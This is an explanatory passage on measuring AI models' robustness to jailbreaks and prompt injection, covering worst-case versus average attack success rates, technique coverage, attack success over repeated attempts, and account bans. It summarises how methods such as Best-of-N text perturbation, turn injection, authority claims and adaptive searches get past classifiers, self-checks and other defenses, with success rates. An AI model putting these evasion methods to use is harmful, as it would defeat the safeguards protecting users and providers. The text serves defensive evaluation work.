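Mia and colleagues found a similar gap between the stages of an agent's work. Under TRACE, an attack aimed at an agent's planning, the judge marked 91% of the planning as unsafe but 12% of the final answers as harmful. Self Eval reduced the harmful answers to zero, but 94% of the planning was still unsafe. Measured only by the ASR of its final answers, this agent would look perfectly safe. For an agent that can act before it answers, a tester would have to count a request as broken if any stage failed.

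### Is the worst case the right standard?

Maple and colleagues argue that the best variant's attack success rate does not fully represent what an attacker can do, because an attacker can use several variants. They are responding to critics who consider that rate sufficient, and they agree that it correctly describes the strongest single variant.

A more serious criticism applies to the best and the union alike. If nearly every model fails a worst-case test, the test can't separate good models from bad ones. Three models from Fang and colleagues' experiment show the problem:

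| Model | Mean ASR over 30 attacks | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 100% |

The two models' mean ASRs are 70 points apart, but their highest ASRs are 18 points apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo complied with at least half of the requests under every attack, while GPT-OSS-120B resisted 15 attacks completely, and the highest ASR doesn't show most of that difference. A union over a long enough list of variants has the same problem, as with the 100% for bijection learning on Mistral-7B.

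Many people who want harmful help will try one or two things and give up, so a model that stops most of those attempts prevents some harm even if an expert can always get through. Carlini and colleagues, who argue for worst-case testing, concede that attackers may have little financial motive to fool a self-driving car's recognition of road signs, a common example in their field.

But the usual mean doesn't measure ordinary misuse, because it gives each attack on the list the same weight however many people use it. The 15 attacks that never worked on GPT-OSS-120B get half the weight in its average, and there is no reason to think they make up half of real attempts. Estimating ordinary misuse would require data on how often people use each attack, and usage would shift as soon as people heard which attacks worked.

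Ordinary users may also come closer to the optimum than the criticism assumes. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes trying every known jailbreak on each request as the obvious best strategy, and tests software that chooses jailbreaks for the user. The software uses a bandit algorithm, which tries many jailbreaks and gradually favors those that succeed. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, the algorithm reached an ASR of 67.2%, compared with 5.1% for a simpler method that tried every jailbreak on a few requests and kept the most successful one. The researchers deliberately ordered the requests to mislead the simpler method, so the usual difference is probably smaller. Neither method requires the user to know which jailbreak is best.

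Averages are especially poor at revealing rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone looking for it might find it quickly.

Worst-case scores can vary widely. With the same 36 variants of bijection learning, the union was 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, 85% for Qwen3-0.6B and 100% for Mistral-7B. Mia and colleagues tested 16 defenses, and each defense's highest ASR fell between 0% and 66%. Those tests used published attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular defense might well do better.

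When every model fails, testers can compare how hard each one was to break. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. Two models that each have such a jailbreak get the same result on a pass-or-fail test, but one jailbreak may cost far more to find than the other.

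## How can the number of different working techniques be measured?

Technique coverage measures how many techniques work on a model. This number can differ even among models that all fail a worst-case test. Two models may each have an attack that nearly always succeeds, but if only one technique breaks the first and 30 break the second, the second model's developers have much more work to do.

To measure it, a tester fixes a list of techniques, attacks the target with each of them on many requests, labels every successful attack with the techniques it contains, and counts the entries on the list that have at least one success. If the list has m techniques, and xᵢⱼ is 1 when technique j broke request i and 0 when it didn't, then

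Technique coverage = (1/m) × Σⱼ [maxᵢ xᵢⱼ]

Union coverage comes from the same grid of results but counts requests instead of techniques.

The labeling step is needed even when the tester knows which technique each attack was meant to use, because language models write many of these attacks and don't always follow instructions. Damianakis and Psounis had a model write prompt injections for one named technique at a time, and only 78% of the successful ones contained that technique. Many attacks also combine several techniques. Labeling the text alone, without regard to who wrote it or why, applies the same standard to all attackers.

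### Why an omitted technique matters

Damianakis and Psounis use an inequality to express the point made earlier, that leaving out techniques can overstate robustness but not understate it. Group the techniques into classes, and let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best attacker who may use only class c. If C is the full set of classes and S is the set that a test includes, then

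min R(c) over c in S ≥ min R(c) over c in C

Suppose a model survives 90%, 80% and 40% of scenarios against three classes. Leaving out the third class gives a worst case of 80%, which is twice the true figure. A test gets the minimum right only if it includes the weakest class (or one equally weak), and nobody knows in advance which class that is.

The inequality holds for any set of numbers, so it can't show how large the overstatement is in practice. For that, Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). By their account, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only turn injection, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's format, the model survived in 36%.

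This result is surprising because an attacker who can use every technique can always choose turn injection, so an ideal general search would do at least as well as one restricted to turn injection. But the general search broke 40% of scenarios and the restricted one broke 64%, so the general search missed a working attack in at least 24% of scenarios. Letting an attacker adapt freely doesn't guarantee that it will try each technique hard enough.

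Fixed tests leave gaps too. In their earlier work on PIAtlas, a list of prompt-injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis found that the usual agent benchmarks include only two to four of its six classes. These gaps can carry over into models, because developers train on the attacks that red teaming finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite experiments on a defense called ReTA, where adding machine-written attacks that mostly followed two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

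### AutoPI and its list of techniques

PIAtlas sorts injections by how they are built, rather than by where the attacker hides them or what the attacker wants. Each class exploits one stage in a simplified account of how a model turns text into behavior.

| Stage that the attack exploits | Example of a technique | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing and ranking instructions | Overriding earlier instructions | 7 | 26 |
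| Attributing text to a source | Disguise as structured data | 5 | 14 |
| Reading the text | Switching languages | 8 | 29 |
| Weighing reasons to comply | Claiming authority | 7 | 32 |
| Judging the situation | Framing the task as fiction | 4 | 13 |
| Choosing a form of response | Forcing a format | 3 | 18 |

That makes six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In each scenario, AutoPI, the attack system that Damianakis and Psounis built, first tries one ready-made template. A language model then writes one injection for each sub-technique, and a judge model diagnoses the failures so that the first model can write three new versions of each. This allows up to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario, though AutoPI stops at its first success.

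The main test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 949 scenarios. Each pairs a user's ordinary task, such as summarizing an article, with an attacker's goal, such as sending someone a phishing link. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The target was the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers: PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies; Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model; and AutoDojo, in which a language model keeps improving its injections.

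| Attack on Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made template | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 87.4% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo (without the hardest scenarios) | 62.2% | 21 | 38 |

AutoPI's full search succeeded with 91% of the techniques, and no rival exceeded 65%. Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI, but more than 99% of its successful attacks contained a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model only on those attacks would learn little about the other techniques. AutoPI had more attempts per scenario than PIMiner or Climbing the Hill, which had 100 each, but the extra attempts don't explain its lead, because it had already reached 24 techniques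 by its hundredth attempt.

The two AutoPI rows show that the search strategy matters more than the system. Each method made 529 attempts. Rewriting the template broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the full search broke 42.9% using 31. Nearly all the successful rewrites kept at least one technique from the original template.

The table also shows that technique coverage depends on both the attacker and the target. The adaptive searches found between 20 and 31 working techniques against the same model, Qwen3.6-35B. Each count is a minimum for the model, because a search can miss techniques that work. The three techniques that AutoPI's full search missed each succeeded for at least one other attacker, so every technique on the list worked at least once. Comparing two models therefore requires the same attacker, with the same budget, on both.

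Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, was much harder to break. On a sample of 97 scenarios, AutoPI's full search succeeded in six, using nine techniques from five classes. Climbing the Hill succeeded in five, using seven techniques from four classes. PIMiner also succeeded in five, using four techniques from two classes. AutoDojo succeeded in four of the 57 scenarios it supports, using one technique.

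Damianakis and Psounis describe this as class-level coverage 25% to 400% higher than the rivals', which is accurate but means five classes against four, two and one. The ready-made template, which contains five techniques from three classes, broke four scenarios by itself. AutoPI broke only two scenarios that the template had not. The Haiku result shows that the model resists these attackers well, but it provides too little data to rank the attackers or determine how many techniques could work.

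### Other things to count

A tester can also group attacks by what they achieve and where they enter, then count the groups. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment, such as an unauthorized payment caused by a false notice in a transaction record. Each combination counts once, however many times it succeeds. The paper's attack success rate is the share of all tests that succeed, so repeating a successful attack raises it.

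Their system has one component that looks for new vulnerabilities and another that repeats and extends known ones. The two ASPIRE searches described earlier each used only one of them. The extending search found far fewer vulnerabilities because it stayed with possibilities identified before testing began. Using both components gave a higher success rate (52.4%) and found more vulnerabilities (96) than using either alone, so a tester needn't always choose between success and breadth.

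He and colleagues then tested three defenses on an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. MELON reruns the agent with the user's task masked to expose actions that don't depend on that task. PI-Guard is a separate model that detects injections. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn.

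| Defense | ASR, AgentDojo | ASR, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities | Working injection methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 | 6 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 | 6 |

PI-Guard lowered the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities, 18 compared with PI-Guard's 12. None of the defenses fully blocked any of the six injection methods. The 96 vulnerabilities come from a handful of methods applied in many places for many purposes. A developer deciding which tools to restrict would want the vulnerability count, but someone asking how many ways of writing an injection still work would want the method count in the last column.

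The gap of six vulnerabilities between MELON and PI-Guard could be luck, because the search adapts to each defense and doesn't run the same tests every time. With Spotlighting in place, for instance, the number of vulnerabilities fell from 96 to 89, but the number of action tools that the attacks exploited rose from 52 to 58. It's hard to see how marking untrusted text would expose new tools, and it seems at least as likely that the search took a different course.

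For jailbreaks, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, count kinds of harm. Their risk coverage rate is the share of risk categories, such as cybersecurity misuse or sexual content, in which at least one attack succeeds:

Risk coverage rate = (number of categories with ASR above 0) / (number of categories)

Wu and colleagues optimized attacks separately against each open model. Among 11 models of similar size, OpenChat-3.5-7B had the highest average attack success rate (ASR), 67.6%, but the lowest risk coverage, 39.4%. Zephyr-7B-Beta had an ASR of 44.8% and a risk coverage of 83.5%. They conclude that OpenChat is more vulnerable overall but safer in more categories.

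That conclusion depends on how the attacks are spread over the categories. If every category had the same number of attacks, a model broken in 39.4% of categories couldn't have an ASR above 39.4%, even if every attack in those categories succeeded. For OpenChat's two figures to describe the same attacks, the broken categories must contain at least 67.6% of them. Five of the 11 models have an ASR above their risk coverage rate. The unbroken categories probably had few attacks each, so some may have remained unbroken only because they were barely tested. Publishing the number of attacks and successes in each category would settle this.

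### Who wrote the list?

A coverage figure depends on how finely the list divides attacks. Against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered 100% of the classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill also covered 100% of the classes, so class coverage doesn't distinguish these three quite different attackers. Splitting one successful technique into five entries would also change the percentage, even if the attacks and the model stayed the same.

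Overlapping entries cause another problem, because one attack can be counted several times for the same idea. Damianakis and Psounis therefore require a list whose entries don't overlap and all describe how an injection is built. They also warn that the denominator will grow as people catalog new techniques. A result of 31 out of 34 could become 31 out of 40 with no new test, so a coverage figure should be reported with the list's name and version.

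Techniques missing from the list aren't counted. AutoPI, for example, neither runs optimizers that search for strings of characters nor chooses where to hide an injection, so even complete coverage of its list wouldn't show whether those techniques work.

Damianakis and Psounis also wrote PIAtlas. AutoPI uses it to generate attacks, and the tests use it to count them, so the high score could simply reflect the attacker and the scorer sharing a list. A rival might use several methods that PIAtlas groups under one heading. Damianakis and Psounis made several checks for this. They showed the labelers (three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5) only the text of each injection, and they compared attackers using equal numbers of successes.

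| Average number of techniques found in | AutoPI, full search | PIMiner | Climbing the Hill | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 AgentDojo successes | 22.9 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| 132 AgentDojo successes where the template had failed | 26.0 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| 8 successes on IPI Arena | 8.8 | 16.9 | 13.5 | not run |

AutoPI stays ahead on AgentDojo, though its lead over PIMiner shrinks to 2.5 techniques in the first row. The order reverses on IPI Arena, a second benchmark with 41 scenarios. PIMiner's injections there contain 5.2 techniques on average, compared with 1.6 for AutoPI's, so PIMiner collects credits faster when there are few successes. PIMiner also leads on AgentDojo if the sample is cut to eight, and AutoPI overtakes it there only at about 60 successes.

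The remaining check doesn't use the list. It replaces the attacker's goals with placeholders, uses an encoder model to turn each injection into a point in space, and measures how far apart the points are. With the first encoder, the average distance on AgentDojo was 0.47 for AutoPI and 0.45 for PIMiner. With the second, it was 0.53 for PIMiner and at most 0.50 for AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis also used the first encoder for PIAtlas, with an instruction to represent rhetorical strategy, so it is the less independent of the two. When they left out the scenarios that the template had already broken, AutoPI had the higher average with both encoders.

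On balance, AutoPI seems to produce more varied attacks on AgentDojo than Climbing the Hill or AutoDojo. Its advantage over PIMiner is less certain and depends on the measure. A stronger check would score all the attackers on a list that none of their developers had written. Damianakis and Psounis say AutoPI can use other lists but haven't yet run it with one.

### Why more successes reveal more techniques

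The comparison at equal sample sizes matters because coverage tends to grow with the number of successes. If technique j appears in a share qⱼ of an attacker's successes, and the successes are independent, the expected number of techniques among k of them is

Σⱼ [1 − (1 − qⱼ)ᵏ]

AutoPI had roughly 400 successes against Qwen3.6-35B and six against Haiku 5.5, so part of the drop from 31 techniques to nine would occur even if the same techniques worked in the same proportions on both models. A technique that appears in 1% of successes has about a 6% chance of appearing among six successes, a 63% chance among 98, and a 98% chance among 400.

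Coverage can be low because a model resists most techniques completely, or because it resists all of them most of the time and too few attacks succeed to show the variety. Plotting the number of different techniques found against the number of successful attacks would help to distinguish these cases. If the curve flattens early, further successes mostly use techniques already found, at least for that attacker.

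Equal-sized samples leave out rare techniques. AutoPI's full search found 31 techniques, but an average sample of 98 contained only 22.9, so several of them succeeded just a few times. Whether a technique that works once in hundreds of scenarios deserves full credit depends on what the developer wants to know. Attackers can still use it, but the developer may need to fix other techniques first.

### Credit without weight

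Technique coverage gives equal credit to a technique that succeeds once and one that succeeds 500 times. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each got credit for the whole class of attacks that reframe the situation, although each had one success in it. AutoPI had 16, spread over all four techniques in the class. He and colleagues supplement their counts with normalized entropy, which measures how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread over K categories:

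H = −Σ pₖ ln(pₖ) / ln(K)

Here pₖ is the share of vulnerabilities in category k. If five categories have 20% each, the entropy is 1. If one has 96% and the other four have 1% each, it is about 0.14, although coverage is 100% in both cases. When Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the ASPIRE search, the entropy over consequences was 0.90. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it was 0.59, because the successes were concentrated in fewer kinds of consequence.

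Entropy doesn't measure harm either. An injection that makes an agent send a silly message counts the same as one that makes it transfer money, and a technique that works only on mild requests counts as much as one that works on dangerous ones. Readers need each technique's ASR, preferably broken down by severity of harm, to spot a case like defense A in the earlier example, where the only technique that worked succeeded on every request.

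One wrong label can also add a technique that never worked to the count. On 64 calibration texts, 11% of the sub-techniques that a single labeling call assigned were wrong, judged against one author's decisions. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this risk by requiring two of three calls to agree, or all three for Haiku 5.5. But the labeling model's safety filter blocked some calls, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes against Qwen3.6-35B and 5% of Climbing the Hill's. This could have lowered the rivals' counts by a few techniques.

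Even a correct label shows only that a technique was present. If a successful injection claims authority, imitates a system message and appeals to urgency, all three are credited with the success, although one might have been enough. To find out which ones matter, a tester would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the attack each time.

### Coverage of what?

"Coverage" can mean the share of listed techniques that testers tried or the share that succeeded. A test that tries 90% of the techniques on a list is thorough relative to that list. If 90% of the techniques succeed, the model is poorly defended against them, although the developer of a red-teaming tool may advertise that figure as a strength of the tool.

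Both meanings can occur in one paper. Wu and colleagues compare benchmarks by the number of conditions each covers (169 for their own, 11 for HarmBench), then compare models by the share of risk categories in which an attack succeeded. A large number is desirable in the first comparison but worrying in the second. He and colleagues report that their system covered 60 of the 61 tools through which an agent reads outside content, and treat this as evidence of a thorough search. When they compare defenses, they count the same 60 as tools that the attacks exploited.

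Suppose testers report that three of 34 techniques worked against a model. That is encouraging if they made a serious effort with all 34, but not if they tried only five. A report should state how many techniques are on the list, how many the testers tried, how many attempts they made with each, and how many techniques worked.

The number of attempts matters because a test can include a technique but rarely try it. AutoPI stops at the first success in each scenario, and most of the obfuscation techniques come near the end of its order, so it tries them only in scenarios where the earlier ones have failed. On IPI Arena, the model writing the injections produced nothing usable in 24% of the sweep's attempts because it refused to pursue some of the attackers' goals. Against Qwen3.6-35B, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques never appeared in a successful AutoPI injection. Some of them may have come too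 late in the order.

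## How much does an attacker gain by trying again?

A larger budget lets an attacker search more techniques and make more attempts at each request. ASR at N measures the effect of those extra attempts. It is the share of requests that an attacker breaks at least once within N attempts, so ASR at 1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate.

### Calculating ASR at N

A tester could measure ASR at 10 by making exactly ten attempts at each request. A longer log gives a steadier estimate, and it also gives the rate at every smaller budget. Suppose the tester makes M attempts at a request and k of them succeed. Someone who had made only N of those attempts, picked at random, would have missed every success with probability C(M − k, N) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate

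ASR at N = average over requests of [1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)]

If fewer than N of the attempts failed, every choice of N includes a success and the bracket equals 1.

For a request that succeeded once in 100 attempts, the formula gives a 10% chance of success within ten attempts. With five successes in 100, the chance is 42%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − k/M)ᴺ, treats k/M as the true chance of success per attempt, but its results tend to be too low. For the request with one success, it gives an ASR at 100 of 63%, although the tester succeeded within those 100 attempts.

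The tester has to make all M attempts, even after one succeeds, and the order of the attempts must not matter. PAIR's tenth prompt depends on the answers to its first nine, so its attempts can't be reordered. To measure how much PAIR's results vary, a tester has to rerun the whole search. Nguyen and colleagues likewise warn that several responses within one run aren't repeated trials of the attack.

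### The same average can give very different results

The average success rate per attempt doesn't determine ASR at N. Here are three invented models, each with an average of 1%:

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% on one request in ten, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% on one request in 100, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

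An attacker gains nothing by retrying if a few requests always succeed and the rest never do, and gains the most if every request has the same chance of success. So if attempts are independent and succeed at an average rate of p, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts (ASR at N) is between p and 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1% and N at 100, the range is 1% to 63%.

Real models fall somewhere between these limits. VentureBeat reported prompt-injection results from the system card of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts broke 78.6% of scenarios. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, because if each attempt had a 17.8% chance in every scenario, 20 attempts would have broken 98% of them. Safeguards lowered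 the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured this spread directly on small open models by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of each prompt. A request one standard deviation harder than the median had about a seventh of the median request's chance of success on Llama-3.1-8B, and more than half of it on Qwen2.5-3B. Repeated attempts should therefore succeed on harder requests soon after easier ones on Qwen, but may take a long time to succeed on the hardest requests on Llama.

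### Ten thousand attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed how effective simple retrying can be. The attack makes random changes to a request, such as changing capitalization or shuffling letters within words, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. It needs no access to the model's internals and does not use failed attempts to choose later ones.

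The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and made up to 10,000 attempts at each. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. For images, they drew the request as text with random fonts, colors and positions. For audio, they changed the speed, pitch and background noise of a spoken request.

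| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Plain text requests sent only once succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never against Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers, which are meant to interrupt harmful answers as the model produces them.

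Hughes and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts per request succeeded on 41% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o, where the whole run cost $9. These figures are probably somewhat too high. The search stopped at the first success for each request, and the researchers then shuffled the logged attempts to estimate success rates at smaller budgets. A success that took 200 attempts would therefore have a 50% chance of being counted as a success within 100, while one that took 50 would always be counted. Shuffling doesn't change the rates at the full budget.

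Best-of-N usually succeeded because the model happened to give a harmful answer, and only sometimes because the attack found a prompt that worked reliably. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again, they got a harmful answer about 30% of the time on average. Retrying also combines well with other attacks. By itself, filling the prompt with examples of a model complying worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding it to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

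### Do newer models hold up better?

All of these models are out of date. Anthropic alone has released several generations since, up to the one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Newer tests of repeated attempts mostly concern prompt injection, and their attackers usually revise each attempt based on the previous one.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacker started with an existing injection and could make up to 64 attempts per task, stopping at the first success. The table shows five of the seven. Its middle column gives the upper limit from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴, on what 64 independent repeats of the original injections could achieve.

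| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | Limit for 64 plain repeats | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.4% |

Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 after one attempt but is far less safe after 64. On GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the adaptive attacker did much better than plain repetition could have, so revising the injections must have raised the chance of success per attempt. The results for Sonnet 5 could have come from repetition alone. The limits on what repetition could achieve are rough, because GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate of 0.49% represents only five tasks, but doubling that rate would raise its limit to only 47%.

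Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.6% of tasks, while those that had to change something in an application succeeded on 7.9%. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.4% and 28.5%.

Revising attempts doesn't always help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a jailbreak attacker that had ten turns and learned after each one whether it had evaded a monitor and whether the model had complied. In early tests, it did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn would have.

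The skill of the attacking model may explain part of this difference. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had teams of AI agents search for injections and share notes and their best results. Attempts earned partial credit for making the target call the right tool with the wrong details, so the agents could learn from near misses. Every model they tested was less resistant to more capable attacking models. Fewer than 1% of the injections that people wrote for an earlier public competition had worked on some recent Gemini models, but the researchers concluded that even models with such records remain vulnerable.

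For jailbreaks, the gains from further revision can fall quickly. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at its first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. The study interprets this as diminishing returns from more steps. Each added step does bring less, but a tester who stopped after the first would have missed almost half of the successes.

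Some developers now publish both the success rate per attempt and the break rate, which is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both. For cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated attacker could still find a working path in most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, it found one in fewer than half. The report notes that this attacker deliberately explores many unproductive routes, which lowers the rate per attempt without making the model any safer.

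### A defense that stops 99.8% of attempts

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how little the rate per attempt may reveal. They again made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on the open model Gemma-2-9B, using one programming-task prompt per request. They ran the test once with the self-check SAGE and once with the LlamaGuard-3 classifier.

| Defense | Attempts that failed | Successful attempts, of 10,000 | Requests broken, of 100 |
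|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 23 | 12 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 95.6% | 444 | 10 |

The classifier let through 444 successful attempts, 19 times as many as SAGE's 23, but the two defenses failed on about the same number of requests. The classifier's successful attempts fell on ten requests, an average of 44 each, while SAGE's fell on 12, or about two each. Zhang and colleagues say the gap between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defenses.

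SAGE is still the better defense against an attacker who makes fewer attempts. For a budget of ten attempts, the estimator gives SAGE an expected loss of at most about two requests, however the 23 successful attempts against it were distributed. The classifier would lose at least 4.4, its average loss on a single attempt. So SAGE's high rate of failed attempts is useful, but less so as the attacker's budget grows.

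SemanticSmooth, a defense that rewords a request several times and takes a vote on the answers, shows the same weakness on Llama-3.1-8B. It cut the share of successful attempts from 50% to 33%, but the number of requests that succeeded at least once within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93. The test also favored the defense, because SemanticSmooth's internal judge saw the original request without the attacker's disguise.

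### Retrying a random verdict

SAGE's verdict is part of the model's randomly sampled answer, so an attacker who resends a request may get a different verdict. To measure how much this helps, Zhang and colleagues lowered the model's temperature from 1 to 0, which removes most of the randomness. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which asks a separate model whether the request is harmful and always runs that model at temperature 0. The table shows how many of 100 requests succeeded within 100 attempts at each temperature.

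| Model | No defense | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On the three smaller models, removing the randomness prevented 73% to 100% of the successful attacks against SAGE, compared with 12% to 24% with no defense. Successful attacks against SelfDefend fell much less than those against SAGE. The pattern was similar on the 70-billion-parameter model, but the difference between the two defenses could be due to chance. Lowering the temperature can also change how willing a model is to comply, and the comparison with the undefended model corrects for only part of that.

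Zhang and colleagues advise developers to screen requests in a separate call that gives the same verdict every time. They measured only how this affects attacks, but a separate call could also add delay, expense and refusals of harmless requests. A random verdict can also hold up better over 100 attempts. At temperature 1, attacks on Gemma and Qwen succeeded for fewer requests with SAGE than with SelfDefend.

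These numbers can't be combined with those from the other tables, and the researchers compare results only within a single table. SAGE lost 67 requests on Llama-3.1-8B in the earlier experiment and 59 here because the researchers collected the results in separate rounds and corrected an error in the attack between rounds.

### When is another attempt really another attempt?

ASR at 100 represents an attacker's 100 attempts only if the attempts differ in some way that could change the result. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their attempts didn't. The programming-task attack produced one fixed prompt per request, and they had set the model to temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 answers differed only because of tiny numerical variations in how the server processed them. Every answer was genuine, so the team couldn't have caught the mistake by reading the answers one by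 one. They found the same error in some of their earlier experiments, raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole set.

One recommended check is to divide the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then report the median over all requests. In the repaired main experiments, this median was between 0.97 and 1. A low value is only a warning that attempts may have been repeated, because a filter that blocks everything returns the same refusal each time. A high value doesn't prove that the attempts differed, since a model can word the same refusal in 100 ways. Testers should probably also report the number of distinct prompts.

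Different prompts may not give an attacker independent chances of success. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 versions of each request through two classifiers, changing either random characters or the wording. They normalized the text before passing it to WildGuard.

| Change to the prompt | Requests that got past LlamaGuard-3 | Requests broken | Requests that got past WildGuard | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
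| Random characters | 53 | 16 | 93 | 78 |
| Wording | 86 | 52 | 67 | 26 |

New wording got past LlamaGuard-3 more easily, while random characters got past WildGuard more easily, although both methods typically produced 100 different prompts per request. A tester who tried only one kind of change could therefore pick the wrong classifier. The model behind the classifier also refused many of the requests that got through. When the team repeated the fixed programming-task prompt instead, LlamaGuard-3 blocked all 100 attempts for 86 requests and none of them for ten others.

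An attacker loses less by repeating one prompt instead of varying it when there is no classifier. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that an injection attack on a very small open model would succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time if the attacker varied the prompt, and 93.6% of the time if the attacker repeated it. On larger models, the benefit of variety can be much greater. With 500 attempts, Hughes and colleagues' altered text prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeats of the plain text, depending on the model. The altered prompts still worked at temperature 0, though their success rate after 10,000 attempts was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower.

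It is less clear how an attacker should divide a budget between new versions and repeats of the same version. Biroli writes that Hughes and colleagues found it no more efficient to sample several answers to each version, but Biroli finds that doing so can save computing. Biroli's targets had no filters, so that saving wouldn't carry over to a service with an input classifier.

### Detection and bans

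On a commercial service, someone who sends thousands of versions of a harmful request may lose the account long before one works. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider bans the attacker after each failure with probability d. The chance of success before a ban is

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and the provider never bans accounts, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If each failed attempt also has a 1% chance of getting the account banned (d), the attacker's overall chance of success drops to 50%, even with no limit on attempts. If d is 10%, it drops to 9%. But an attacker with ten accounts that the provider can't link would still succeed 62% of the time at the 10% ban rate, so the provider has to recognize the same attacker across accounts.

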